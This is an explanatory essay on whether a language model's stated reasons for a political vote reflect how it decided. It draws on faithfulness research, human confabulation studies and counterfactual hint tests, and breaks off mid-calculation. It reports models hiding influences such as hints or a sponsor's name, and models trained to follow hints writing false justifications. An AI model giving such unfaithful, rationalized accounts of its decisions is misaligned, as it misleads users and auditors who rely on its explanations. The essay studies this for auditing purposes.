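# Whether an AI model's stated reasons for a vote show how it decided, and what auditors need to see

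## How a language model casts a vote and gives its reasons

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program is good at predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because a model will respond to almost any question, researchers also ask it political ones, such as whether it would support a parliamentary motion, how a particular legislator will vote, or what would be best for a given voter.

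The result is a *model vote*, a choice for or against a motion, candidate or party that a language model produces when someone asks for one. The term doesn't imply that the model has any conviction or any right to take part in anything. The model usually also supplies a *justification*, meaning the reasons it gives in its visible answer. These tend to be fluent and sensible, but reading them more carefully will not show whether they are faithful, meaning that they match what actually caused the vote.

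In a hypothetical case, someone gives a model the text of a motion to cut the urban speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h, names the party that sponsors it, and asks for a vote. The model votes yes and cites road deaths. Its answer leaves open whether road deaths or the sponsor's name decided the vote.

### How the text comes about

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To produce each token, the program runs all the text so far through its network once, in a step called a forward pass. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. At each layer, the list for one token can take in information from the lists for earlier tokens. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one and adds it to the text (Wollowski, 2024, *Large Language Models*), then runs another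 forward pass to generate the next.

The numbers the network computes during this process are its *activations*. They are the computation itself rather than a description of it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says the model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and that these are "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Anyone who has the model's files can record the activations, but nobody can simply read them as a list of reasons.

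In its barest form, a vote takes little more than one forward pass. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments (a motion is a formal proposal by a member that asks the government to act or expresses a view). Their basic prompt, the text they submitted to the model, allowed it to answer only "for" or "against". They could then look up the probability of each word and compute how firmly the model leaned:

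certainty = max(P_for, P_against) / (P_for + P_against)

If "for" has a probability of 0.6 and "against" 0.2, the certainty is 0.75; a value of 0.5 would mean a toss-up. Something in the model's activations causes the vote, but the model writes nothing to explain it. If a user then asks why, the model will write reasons with the word "for" already in its context.

A reasoning model works through a question in text before it answers. This text is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples and describes two ways of making such a model. Developers can train an existing model on written-out chains of reasoning, or they can use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. The network still produces one token per forward pass, but the pass that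 produces the vote can draw on the hundreds or thousands of tokens the model has already written.

### The order of reason and vote

A forward pass can use what stands to the left of it in the text and nothing to the right. The order of writing therefore limits what can have caused what. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, make the point for models that steer cars and robot arms, by writing the two possible orders as two ways of splitting up a probability. Translated to votes, the split looks like this:

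Reasons first: p(reasons, vote | prompt) = p(reasons | prompt) × p(vote | prompt, reasons)

Vote first: p(reasons, vote | prompt) = p(vote | prompt) × p(reasons | prompt, vote)

When the vote comes first, its probability depends on the prompt alone. The reasons depend on the vote and cannot have influenced it.

The written reason cannot have caused the vote, but the consideration it mentions could have. When the model wrote "yes" to the speed limit, its activations may well have carried information about road deaths, and in that case the sentence about road deaths that follows is a true report. But the model could have written the same sentence without that information, because the "yes" was already in the text and the training text presumably contains plenty of arguments for lower speed limits.

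Reasons written before the vote can have a large effect on it. Lin and colleagues took a driving model that reasons in text before it acts, and replaced its reasoning with an incorrect version while leaving the camera image and the model unchanged. The model's F1 score for choosing navigation commands, which penalizes both wrong and missed commands, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. They conclude only that text in this position can change the action, not that it is the only source of the action. A steering command is also very different from a vote on a motion. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that written reasoning never affects what a model does.

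Sometimes, though, a model may have settled on its vote before it writes any reasons. It has already processed the prompt by then, and its activations may already favor one answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues found something similar for a different yes-or-no choice, whether to call an external tool such as a search engine. A simple classifier could usually predict the model's final choice from the activations just before the first word of reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that has to choose whether to intervene in a conversation. Its activations predicted the choice hardly better than the text of the conversation did before the reasoning, but almost perfectly after it. The answer seems to depend on the model and the task, so we can't tell whether a vote was already settled just because the reasons came first.

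### Trace, summary and justification

"The model's reasoning" can mean any of three texts. The *reasoning trace* is what the model writes while it works on the question. A *reasoning summary* is a shorter text that the provider generates from the trace and shows in its place. The *justification* is the part of the final answer that gives reasons.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression and write a legal assessment for each prediction. OpenAI bills its customers for this model's trace but never returns it. Across three ways of prompting, the trace averaged roughly 1,700 to 3,550 tokens and the visible answer about 960 to 1,340, so most of what the model wrote was hidden. The summary of the trace was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending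 on the prompt. Raina and colleagues decided that it contained nothing reliable to score, so they graded only the visible assessment. Developers differ in how much of the trace they let outsiders see.

A reasoning model's hidden trace has been compared to a court's undisclosed deliberations, and the comparison helps explain the order of events. A court writes its judgment for the parties after the judges have conferred, and a reasoning model writes its justification after the trace. Suppose a model is voting on a speed limit, and its answer cites road deaths in one sentence and gives the vote in the next. The reader sees the reason first. But if the trace had already reached "yes" a thousand tokens earlier, the model wrote the justification after making the choice, and someone who sees only the answer cannot tell.

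Even a complete trace contains only the text the model wrote before voting, not its activations. That text may include a remark about the sponsor. The absence of a remark is weaker evidence than its presence, because the sponsor's name can affect the computation without appearing in the text.

### Own vote, prediction and advice

What a justification is supposed to explain depends on what someone asked for. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, asked models for their own view of policy proposals on subjects such as immigration, pensions and vaccination. The model had to judge whether the policy would benefit society as a whole, and the prompt ended with an instruction about the form of the answer: "Return a JSON object containing the 'reason', and 'vote' (either 'Yes' or 'No')." JSON is a plain-text format made up of labeled fields. For the speed limit, an invented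 answer in this form would be:

{"reason": "Lower speeds reduce road deaths.", "vote": "Yes"}

If the model follows the order in the instruction, it writes the reason before the vote, so the reason can influence the vote, which it could not do if the fields were swapped. The two records would contain the same words, and a researcher who later sorts the answers into a table loses the order in which they were written.

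In response to a request like this, the model casts its own vote and justifies it on the merits of the motion. It gives road deaths as its reason for voting yes.

Asking a model to predict someone's vote is different from asking for its own. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, gave models a description of a Member of the European Parliament, in one version a list with name, age, country, national party and European group. They added speeches from the debate, with the speakers' names and parties removed, and told the model to vote for, vote against or abstain, as that member would. In some runs the model wrote out its reasoning before it voted, and in others it answered at once. They also asked for votes without a description of a member, which gives the model's own vote.

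A justification of a predicted vote can explain why the legislator would vote that way or why the model expects her to, and the two are easily confused. Suppose a model predicts that a member will oppose the 30 km/h limit because she represents a rural region where people depend on their cars. That may be a fair account of her motives, but the model may have based its prediction only on her party. Her speeches could confirm her motives, but they would not show how the model made its prediction.

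Advice to a voter concerns neither the model's view nor the voter's likely behavior, but what would be good for the voter, so the justification has to connect the choice to that person's interests. Fulay and colleagues come close to this in experiments with made-up voters. One of them, Margaret Anne Thompson, is a committed Republican in poor health who supports a daughter and grandchildren. The policy is a government pension for everyone over 65. When they asked for a prediction, OpenAI's GPT-4o expected her to vote no and cited her belief in self-reliance. When they asked instead how each outcome would affect her, on a scale from 0 to 100, the same model cited her medical costs and gave the pension 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, against 50 and 40 without it. They turned such scores into a vote with a weight α between 0 and 1:

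U = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

The vote goes to the option with the higher U. For Margaret, that option is yes at any value of α, because yes scores higher on both measures.

One model thus produced opposite votes for one voter on one policy, with sensible reasons each time. The questions were different, so the votes don't contradict each other, but a justification is hard to judge without the request that led to it. An advantage of the scoring method is that anyone can check its last step, which is arithmetic. It is still unclear whether the medical costs had anything to do with the 90, so the question of whether the stated reasons show how the model decided now applies to the score instead of the vote.

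### Road deaths or the sponsor's name

The 30 km/h vote belongs to the first of these types, the model's own choice on a motion. The suspicion about the sponsor is plausible. Chen and colleagues ran a second version of their prompt that attributes each motion to a party, and changed the party while keeping the text the same, to measure how far the name alone moves the vote. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) examines prompts that hint at one of the possible answers, and cases in which the model's reasoning trace argues for that answer without acknowledging the hint. A sponsor's name could work in the same way, so the trace might cite many casualty figures even if the party's name determined which side it argued for.

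The reasons may also come from the prompt. Many motions open with a preamble that argues for them, which Chen and colleagues cut because its persuasive language could sway the models. A model that receives the whole motion can copy a good argument about road deaths from the preamble, even if something else led it to vote yes.

In politics, the reasons given for a vote matter for more than the quality of the argument. Fulay and colleagues take their title from an old dispute over what representatives owe the people they represent. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee follows his or her own judgment. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's position to the electors of Bristol in 1774, telling them that a representative who gives up his judgment to their opinion betrays them. Constituents can check a delegate's votes against what they themselves want, but to assess a trustee's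 judgment they need the reasons.

When a councillor votes for the 30 km/h limit and cites road deaths, people can ask why she opposed safer crossings last year, or whether she would have backed the same motion from a rival party, and they can hold her to her answers at the next election. Her stated reason, like a model's, may be a pretext, but because she gave it in public, she faces consequences for acting against it. A language model faces no such consequences, so its stated reason constrains its next vote only if that reason helped produce this one. If the sponsor's name produced the yes vote, questioning the model about road deaths will tell a citizen very little about how it would vote on the next motion.

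## What separates a faithful justification from a rationalization

Suppose the model voted yes on the 30 km/h limit because of the sponsor's name, but cites road deaths as its reason. The claim about road deaths may still be true and a good argument, and the model may repeat it every time anyone asks. Its only fault is that it is not why the model voted yes, and that fault is easy to confuse with others.

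Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticized many researchers for not distinguishing an explanation's *plausibility* from its *faithfulness*. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its decision.

An explanation can be convincing or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate component for writing explanations, trained on human-written ones. This training rewards text that reads like a person's explanation, whether or not it reflects how the system decided. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An unconvincing explanation would at least put the judge on guard, whereas they think a convincing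 but unfaithful one may be the worst case because there are legal consequences.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also object to comparing explanations with human-provided answers, because this brings in people's ideas of what the model should have done. If a panel of transport economists rated a model's case for the speed limit, or compared it with their own, they would learn how good the case is but not whether it shows how the model decided.

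Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, measured plausibility and faithfulness separately in four models that are now old (two versions of Llama, plus Mistral and Mixtral). The models judged whether short film reviews were positive or negative, then picked out the words that supported the judgment. On the English reviews, three of the four chose much the same words as human annotators, with agreement of 0.53 to 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method that calculates each word's influence from the network itself hardly agreed with the annotators. But when Brandl and Eberle hid the chosen words to see how far the model's judgment weakened, neither kind of selection was more faithful overall. The results show that an explanation can score high for plausibility and only average for faithfulness,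 though they are not evidence about current models or votes.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would find answers with highlighted punctuation less convincing, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

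### True reasons and consistent answers

A stated reason can be faithful even if it is false. If a model misreads a casualty figure of 40 as 400, votes yes because of it and cites 400 deaths, its reason is wrong but it has accurately reported how it decided. Barez, Wu and colleagues define faithfulness more strictly in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They call a reasoning trace faithful only if its steps are sound, the conclusion causally depends on them, and the trace discloses all the relevant causes. Requiring soundness makes sense for a geometry problem, one of their examples. For votes, it seems better to judge soundness separately, because a citizen who learns that a vote rested on a wrong figure can supply the right one and ask again.

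Consistency between answers is separate from faithfulness. A model that backs every motion from one party, and finds a public-safety argument each time, is highly consistent, but its stated reasons may be rationalizations. Another model might vote yes in one conversation and no in the next, because it picks words by probability, and still accurately state what decided each vote.

Inconsistency does count as evidence, though, under an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find behind much of the research. The assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If that holds, a model that votes yes on two nearly identical speed limits and gives unrelated reasons has misreported its reasoning for at least one of them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One inconsistent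 pair is enough to disprove it, but proving it would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them.

They also think the goal should be to learn how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input, not to reach a strict yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find a case where it fails. A model's justifications might be fairly dependable on road safety but worthless on immigration.

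### When a justification is a rationalization

Post-hoc rationalization is narrower than unfaithfulness. It occurs only when the stated reasons played no part in producing the decision, but the speaker presents them as its basis.

Barez and colleagues give an example in which a model is asked for the perimeter of a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt falsely hints that the sides add up to 32. The model might copy 32 from the hint but present it as the result of its own addition, without mentioning the hint.

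Rationalization differs from lying because neither condition depends on what the speaker knows. A councillor who votes for the speed limit to please a donor, but cites road deaths, is lying. A colleague who would have followed her party on any motion, but sincerely thinks the casualty figures persuaded her, is not lying, though both councillors meet the two conditions. To say that a model lied about its vote, we would need more than an unfaithful justification. We would also need evidence that it had usable information about the real cause and gave a different account anyway.

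A justification that leaves out a factor is also different from a rationalization. If road deaths and the sponsor's name both influenced a model's vote, a justification that includes only road deaths is incomplete and possibly very misleading, but the stated reason still helped determine the vote.

Openly defending a choice after the fact is not deceptive. A party spokesman does it for votes he had no part in, and a user can ask a model for the best case for a 30 km/h limit. In both cases, nobody presents the arguments as the cause of a decision. Real prompts often leave unclear whether the stated reasons are meant as causes. Fulay and colleagues asked for a field called "reason" next to the vote, and a model could fill it with what led to its vote or with an argument for the policy. The sentence "Lower speeds reduce road deaths" is only about roads, but a reader who finds it next to a yes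 vote will probably take it as an explanation of how the model decided.

### Four versions of the 30 km/h vote

Difficult cases make the definitions easier to judge. In each case below, the model votes yes and cites road deaths as its reason. The cases differ only in what caused the vote or where the sentence stating the reason came from. The table shows how the model would vote if the facts changed, assuming for simplicity that it always answers the same question the same way.

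| What it took to produce the yes | Vote if the limit saved no lives | Vote if a rival party sponsored it | Vote if both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor's name alone | yes | no | no |
| Road deaths and the sponsor together | no | no | no |
| Either one was enough | yes | yes | no |
| Road deaths alone | no | yes | no |

In the first case, the sponsor's name mattered to the vote but the model doesn't mention it. The top two rows both fit this description. The sentence about road deaths is a rationalization if the name alone decided the vote, but it is true and incomplete if the vote depended on both the name and the road deaths. A finding that the name changes the vote is therefore not enough to show that a model is rationalizing; someone also has to check whether the stated reason affected the vote.

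Cases where either factor alone would have been enough are harder. Barez and colleagues propose that an assertion is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. By that test, both road deaths and the sponsor were irrelevant, since the model would have voted yes because of either one alone, and the vote is left with no cause. Philosophers call such cases overdetermination, and the usual remedy is to change both facts at once or to test each factor with the other removed.

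If road deaths contributed to the vote, the justification is accurate but incomplete. But perhaps the sponsor's name settled the vote, and road deaths would have settled it only if the name had been missing. In that case the model never used its stated reason, and the justification is a rationalization. Both possibilities would produce the same row in the table, so questioning the model could not distinguish them. Examining the network may not always distinguish them either, because many influences add up in the same computation. The practical harm to a citizen is the same in both cases. She will expect the model to oppose the limit if it proves not to save lives, but it will keep supporting the limit as long as that party's name is on the motion.

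A stated reason can also match the cause by luck. Suppose the model based its vote only on road deaths, but would write about road deaths whenever anyone asked about a speed limit, because people who write about speed limits usually do. By the definition, this justification is faithful and not a rationalization, since it names the factor that caused the vote. Yet the model would have written the same sentence if its vote had depended on who sponsored the bill, so the sentence's accuracy here is no reason to trust the model's next justification. An auditor therefore needs to look at many votes, including some in which the obvious reason was not the real one.

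Finally, the model may write "yes" first and an accurate reason afterwards. That reason is "post-hoc" but not a rationalization, because the network used the consideration when it computed the vote. (Jacovi and Goldberg use "post-hoc" differently, for techniques that explain an existing model, in contrast to models designed to be interpretable. They want both to face the same tests.) Reasons written before the vote are still a rationalization if the activations had already determined the vote.

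### The objection that explanations were never about mechanism

All this assumes that a justification should report a cause. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, rejects this kind of demand. He writes that when someone asks a model why it gave an answer, it only writes more text and doesn't produce a record of its activations. Critics conclude from this that models cannot explain themselves.

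Choi thinks that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons which, if true, would make sense of the answer. People don't reply by reporting the activity of their neurons, which they can't access. In his view, people and AI models both explain their answers in terms of content, without transparent access to their own mechanisms. If he is right, critics are wrong to fault a justification for failing to trace the mechanism, because that was never its purpose.

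Much of this seems correct. A citizen who asks why a model voted for the speed limit wouldn't be helped by several billion numbers. Barez and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of reasoning traces, also don't require a one-to-one match with the internal computation.

But a reason at the level of content still has implications that can be false. "I voted yes because of road deaths" implies that the model would be less inclined to vote yes if the limit saved no lives. It also suggests that the sponsor's name, which the model didn't mention, made little difference. The first implication holds only if nothing else would have produced the same vote, as the case of two sufficient causes shows. That complicates the check, but anyone can still do it without knowing what a layer or an activation is.

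A defender could reply that the model's sentence carries no such implication. In that case the sentence is an argument for the motion, like one a spokesman would give, and readers can't use it to predict how the model will vote next time. That is fine as long as the model doesn't present the argument as its reason for voting yes. Choi's phrase "a causal or logical justification at the level of content" covers both a report and an argument, and the objection is persuasive because it leaves unclear which one is meant.

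Choi counts a justification as correct if it is consistent with the structure of the domain. This works well for arithmetic, where most of his examples come from. A woman who has memorized that 3 × 4 is 12 may explain it by adding 3 four times. She didn't get the answer that way, but this hardly matters, because adding would have given her the same answer. In a vote, however, the same facts about speed and casualties are consistent with a yes from someone who puts safety first and with a no from someone who cares more about travel time. Checking the justification against those facts will show whether it is true, but not which consideration determined the model's vote. Choi limits his main claims to domains in which someone can specify what is correct. He says that where correctness depends on a population of evaluators, the measure becomes relative to them, and this is surely the case for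 most contested motions.

### How well people know their own reasons

The comparison with people is the more serious part of the objection, and psychologists were testing it long before language models existed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe what looked like a consumer survey, in which 52 passersby judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, so position had a strong effect. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked about it directly.

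In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the average frequency of the intended answers (here, the brand Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students could remember nearly all of the pairs but almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it, and some of these statements were presumably true.

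Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked for the cause of a choice judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than recalling the cause from memory. People base these judgments on beliefs they share with everyone around them. Fabric quality, unlike position on a table, sounds like a reason for preferring a pair of stockings.

Nisbett and Bellows ran a sharper test of this. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counseling job. The experimenters varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials, and had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had influenced them. Other women, the observers, never saw the file and only said how such details would affect a judgment.

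For intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects of the details. For the other three qualities, the correlations were −0.31 (how much they liked her), 0.14 (how sympathetic she would be) and 0.11 (how flexible). The observers were about as accurate as the readers, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence, and the two groups' answers correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. The readers seemed to gain no advantage from having made the judgment themselves. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that even correct reports are "incidentally correct", because people apply common beliefs about what shows intelligence and those beliefs happen to be right. The lucky match in the speed-limit vote was correct in the same way.

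These findings do not prove that people never know why they choose. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own guesses about what would influence the participants were no better than the participants' guesses. They concede that other factors may have mattered more than the one they varied, so the stated reasons could have been partly right. They also concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics have disputed the statistics of the job-applicant experiment, and one reanalysis found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

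*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a philosophical objection to the usual interpretation of the stocking study. It distinguishes the process of deciding from the psychological causes of that process, and argues that failing to know the causes does not show that introspection of the process itself is untrustworthy. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it helps little with votes, because whether the sponsor's name changed the vote is a question about causes.

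### Reasons for answers that people never gave

Choice-blindness experiments are closer to politics, and the reasons people give in them are less likely to be right. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). One was that the government should not be allowed to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A slip of paper glued over part of the form then came off without the participants noticing, which left their original ratings next to statements with the opposite meaning. The experimenters asked the participants to read out and explain three answers, including two that had been reversed in this way.

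The participants caught slightly under half of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one. The unnoticed reversals shifted answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and participants missed almost a third of the reversals even where they had chosen 1 or 9. Three raters who did not know the original answers then judged from transcripts which position each explanation supported. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. The invented explanations fitted their positions at least as closely as the honest ones did, since the raters' estimates correlated 0.71 with the ratings that participants had been tricked into defending and 0.59 with genuine ratings.

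Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar trick near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Of the 162 people they recruited, 113 were in the group with altered answers. While each participant marked their views on 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions, the experimenter filled in a second form favoring the other side, then stuck it over the first. This changed an average of 6.8 answers per participant. Participants had to justify about four of the altered answers and corrected only 22% of those. As a result, 92% of the group accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp.

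Many of them also changed how they meant to vote. On a 100 mm line between the coalitions, voting intentions moved by an average of 15.9 mm toward the false score, compared with 1.7 mm in a group whose answers nobody had altered. The published headline figure of 48% willing to consider changing sides includes people who were undecided from the start. Ten percent switched coalitions, and a further 19% went from a definite intention to none. Those shares are still large, given that polls found at most a tenth of the electorate open to switching.

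This last result was not clearly replicated when Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Their 56 participants in Buenos Aires noticed only 40% of the altered answers they had to justify, so they too showed choice blindness, but none of those who had chosen a candidate switched. In an online version with 3,106 people, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also reported less confidence in altered answers than in genuine ones, even when they let them stand, so they apparently kept something of their original opinion.

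These people were defending a decision they never made, so strictly speaking they were not rationalizing it. But they showed that a person can give coherent political reasons without access to any decision that those reasons produced. *Depolarizing American voters*, a later study of Democrats and Republicans, suggests that participants treat their own survey answers as behavior to interpret, and infer their reasons from them. A model that writes a case for a "yes" already in its context does something that looks much the same from outside. This does not show that people also invent the reasons for their real answers, but a listener could not have told whether an answer was real from how well the reasons fitted it.

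### The argument that people do it too

Findings like these support a common defense of language models, which one can set out as follows:

1. People often cannot report accurately what caused their choices, and they give plausible reasons instead.
2. Society accepts people's stated reasons all the same, in elections and elsewhere.
3. Models' stated reasons are no less accurate than people's.
4. Speakers whose reasons are equally accurate should face the same standard.
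5. So models should face no higher standard than people.

The claim about people's accuracy is well supported for some situations, though experimenters chose most of them to expose failures. The claim that society accepts such reasons is only partly true. Voters listen to a councillor's explanation, but they also look at her record and donors, and many councils require her to declare her interests because her own account of her motives isn't enough.

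The human experiments cannot establish that models' stated reasons are at least as accurate as people's. That would require a study that measured both on the same votes while varying the same factors. Without such a study, the comparison rests on the fact that both give fluent reasons that are sometimes wrong.

Even if models and people reported their reasons equally accurately, they should not necessarily be held to the same standard. The standard also depends on what other evidence is available and how much damage an error does. Unlike a model, a councillor has to answer for her reasons over the years. But a model's reasons are easier to check than a person's, which is an argument for expecting more of them. A researcher can put a motion to a model in a fresh conversation as often as the budget allows, changing only the sponsor, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could not show the same shopper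 the same stockings twice as if for the first time.

Scale also matters, because a councillor's bias towards a party affects one vote on each motion, while the same bias in a widely used model can appear in every conversation that mentions the party. If the party's name changes the advice in 2% of a million conversations, 20,000 people are nudged in the same direction, each with a sensible reason that doesn't mention the party. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects also tended to make the same mistakes as one another, so human errors don't simply cancel out. But the subjects made them separately, and people with other habits could disagree.

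The remaining difference is that researchers with a model's files can record all its activations, which nobody can do with a brain. The recordings help only as far as someone can interpret them. An outsider who sees only the visible answer is in much the same position as Nisbett and Wilson's interviewers would have been if they hadn't planted the word pairs. They would have heard about the detergent and had no reason to suspect the pairs.

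The argument is a good reason to reject one demand, that a model list every influence on its vote before anyone takes its reasons seriously. No person could meet that demand, and Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method of explanation will. But the argument is an odd reason to trust a model's justification. Nisbett and Wilson drew the opposite lesson from their results, warning social scientists that asking people what had influenced their choices might be quite misleading.

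## Testing stated reasons by changing the facts of the vote

Nisbett and Wilson could check the shoppers' reasons because they knew the stockings were identical. Researchers check language models' reasons in a similar way with a *counterfactual test*, in which they change one fact in the question and see whether the vote changes as the stated reasons imply. The test requires only questions and answers, so people can run it even if the developer doesn't show them the trace or the activations.

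### The planted cue

In the best-known version of this test, a researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favors a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. For the 30 km/h motion, the hint might be a line saying that a professor of transport would vote against it. A model that had voted yes might now vote no and cite slower buses without mentioning the professor.

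Miles Turpin and colleagues did early work of this kind in 2023. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) credit them in *Walk the Talk?* with showing that models' explanations can hide various biases, including a tendency to agree with whatever the user suggests. The models they tested are long out of date. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test, giving hints to two reasoning models. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame (2026). The researchers then rewarded models for giving wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hints, which looks much more like rationalization than merely leaving out a hint does.

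### Whether an unnamed cue makes the reasons unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects to treating every omission as unfaithfulness. A reasoning trace is much shorter than the computation it describes, so it has to leave things out. A hint can also shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to think harder about buses, and those thoughts might then decide the vote.

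Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced, on three small open models, the finding that models often don't mention hints that change their answers. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, a label in the question's metadata, and black squares next to the suggested answer. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. But for some models, more than half of these same traces counted as faithful under other tests, which interfere with the trace or the network. A trace written under the professor hint also made the hinted answer more likely after the hint was removed from the question, so the written steps contributed to the answer.

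For their other argument, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would mention the hint. With the professor hint, that chance reached almost 90% for Gemma 3 4B at 16 attempts, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. More attempts made little difference for the metadata and black-square hints. They take the rise under the professor hint as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness.

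This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of mentioning the hint, the probability of at least one mention is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 13% and k = 16, that comes to 89%. A model that leaves out the hint about seven times in eight could therefore produce the headline figure, but a citizen normally reads only one justification. Zaman and Srivastava consider whether their measure just picks out a few traces that mention the hint by chance, and reply that chance mentions should produce similar growth for all types of hint. But a hint that the model mentions once in 200 attempts would reach only 8% after 16, so its growth would look almost flat.

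Their counts of mentions are also rough because a language model did the counting. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of the other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

The objection rules out reading the Anthropic result as showing that 75% of Claude's traces were fictions. Still, someone reading the trace would usually not have learned about an influence that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava accept the hint test as a measure of whether a model reports a known influence, which is what someone worried about the sponsor's name wants to know. Even if the name only made the model look for casualty figures, and those figures then decided the vote, a citizen who reads the justification will be wrong about how the model would vote if a rival party sponsored the motion.

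Hint tests have also become less useful as models have improved. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests work only on models that fall for the hint, which newer models do less often. They quote Anthropic, which admitted in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful. Changing a sponsor's name may avoid this problem, because the name is an ordinary part of a motion and a model has no obvious reason to treat it as a trick.

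### How much each fact moves the vote

Because a model picks its words by probability, a single vote may change by chance. It is safer to run each version of the facts many times and compare how often the model votes yes and how often its justifications mention each fact.

Matton and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-3.5, now an old model. They asked it to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. Over 100 trials, the model preferred the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and skills but never gender.

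Their full method covers every fact in a question that might matter, which they call concepts. A second language model lists the concepts, proposes other values for each, and rewrites the question with one concept changed at a time. The model under test then answers every version many times. For each concept, Matton and colleagues calculate its *causal effect* (CE), which is how far changing it shifts the distribution of answers:

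CE = average over the changed versions of D(answers to the changed version ‖ answers to the original)

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over the possible answers v of P(v) × ln(P(v) / Q(v))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0 if the two are identical. The *explanation-implied effect* (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original question and its changed versions. The faithfulness score F for a question is the Pearson correlation between the two across all its concepts:

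F = correlation(CE, EE)

F is close to 1 if the explanations most often cite the concepts that matter most, and negative if they tend to cite the ones that matter least.

Suppose the model votes yes to the 30 km/h limit on 70% of runs when party A sponsors it and on 52% when party B does, and that 1% of its justifications name the sponsor as a reason. The sponsor's causal effect is then

0.52 × ln(0.52 / 0.70) + 0.48 × ln(0.48 / 0.30) = −0.155 + 0.226 = 0.071

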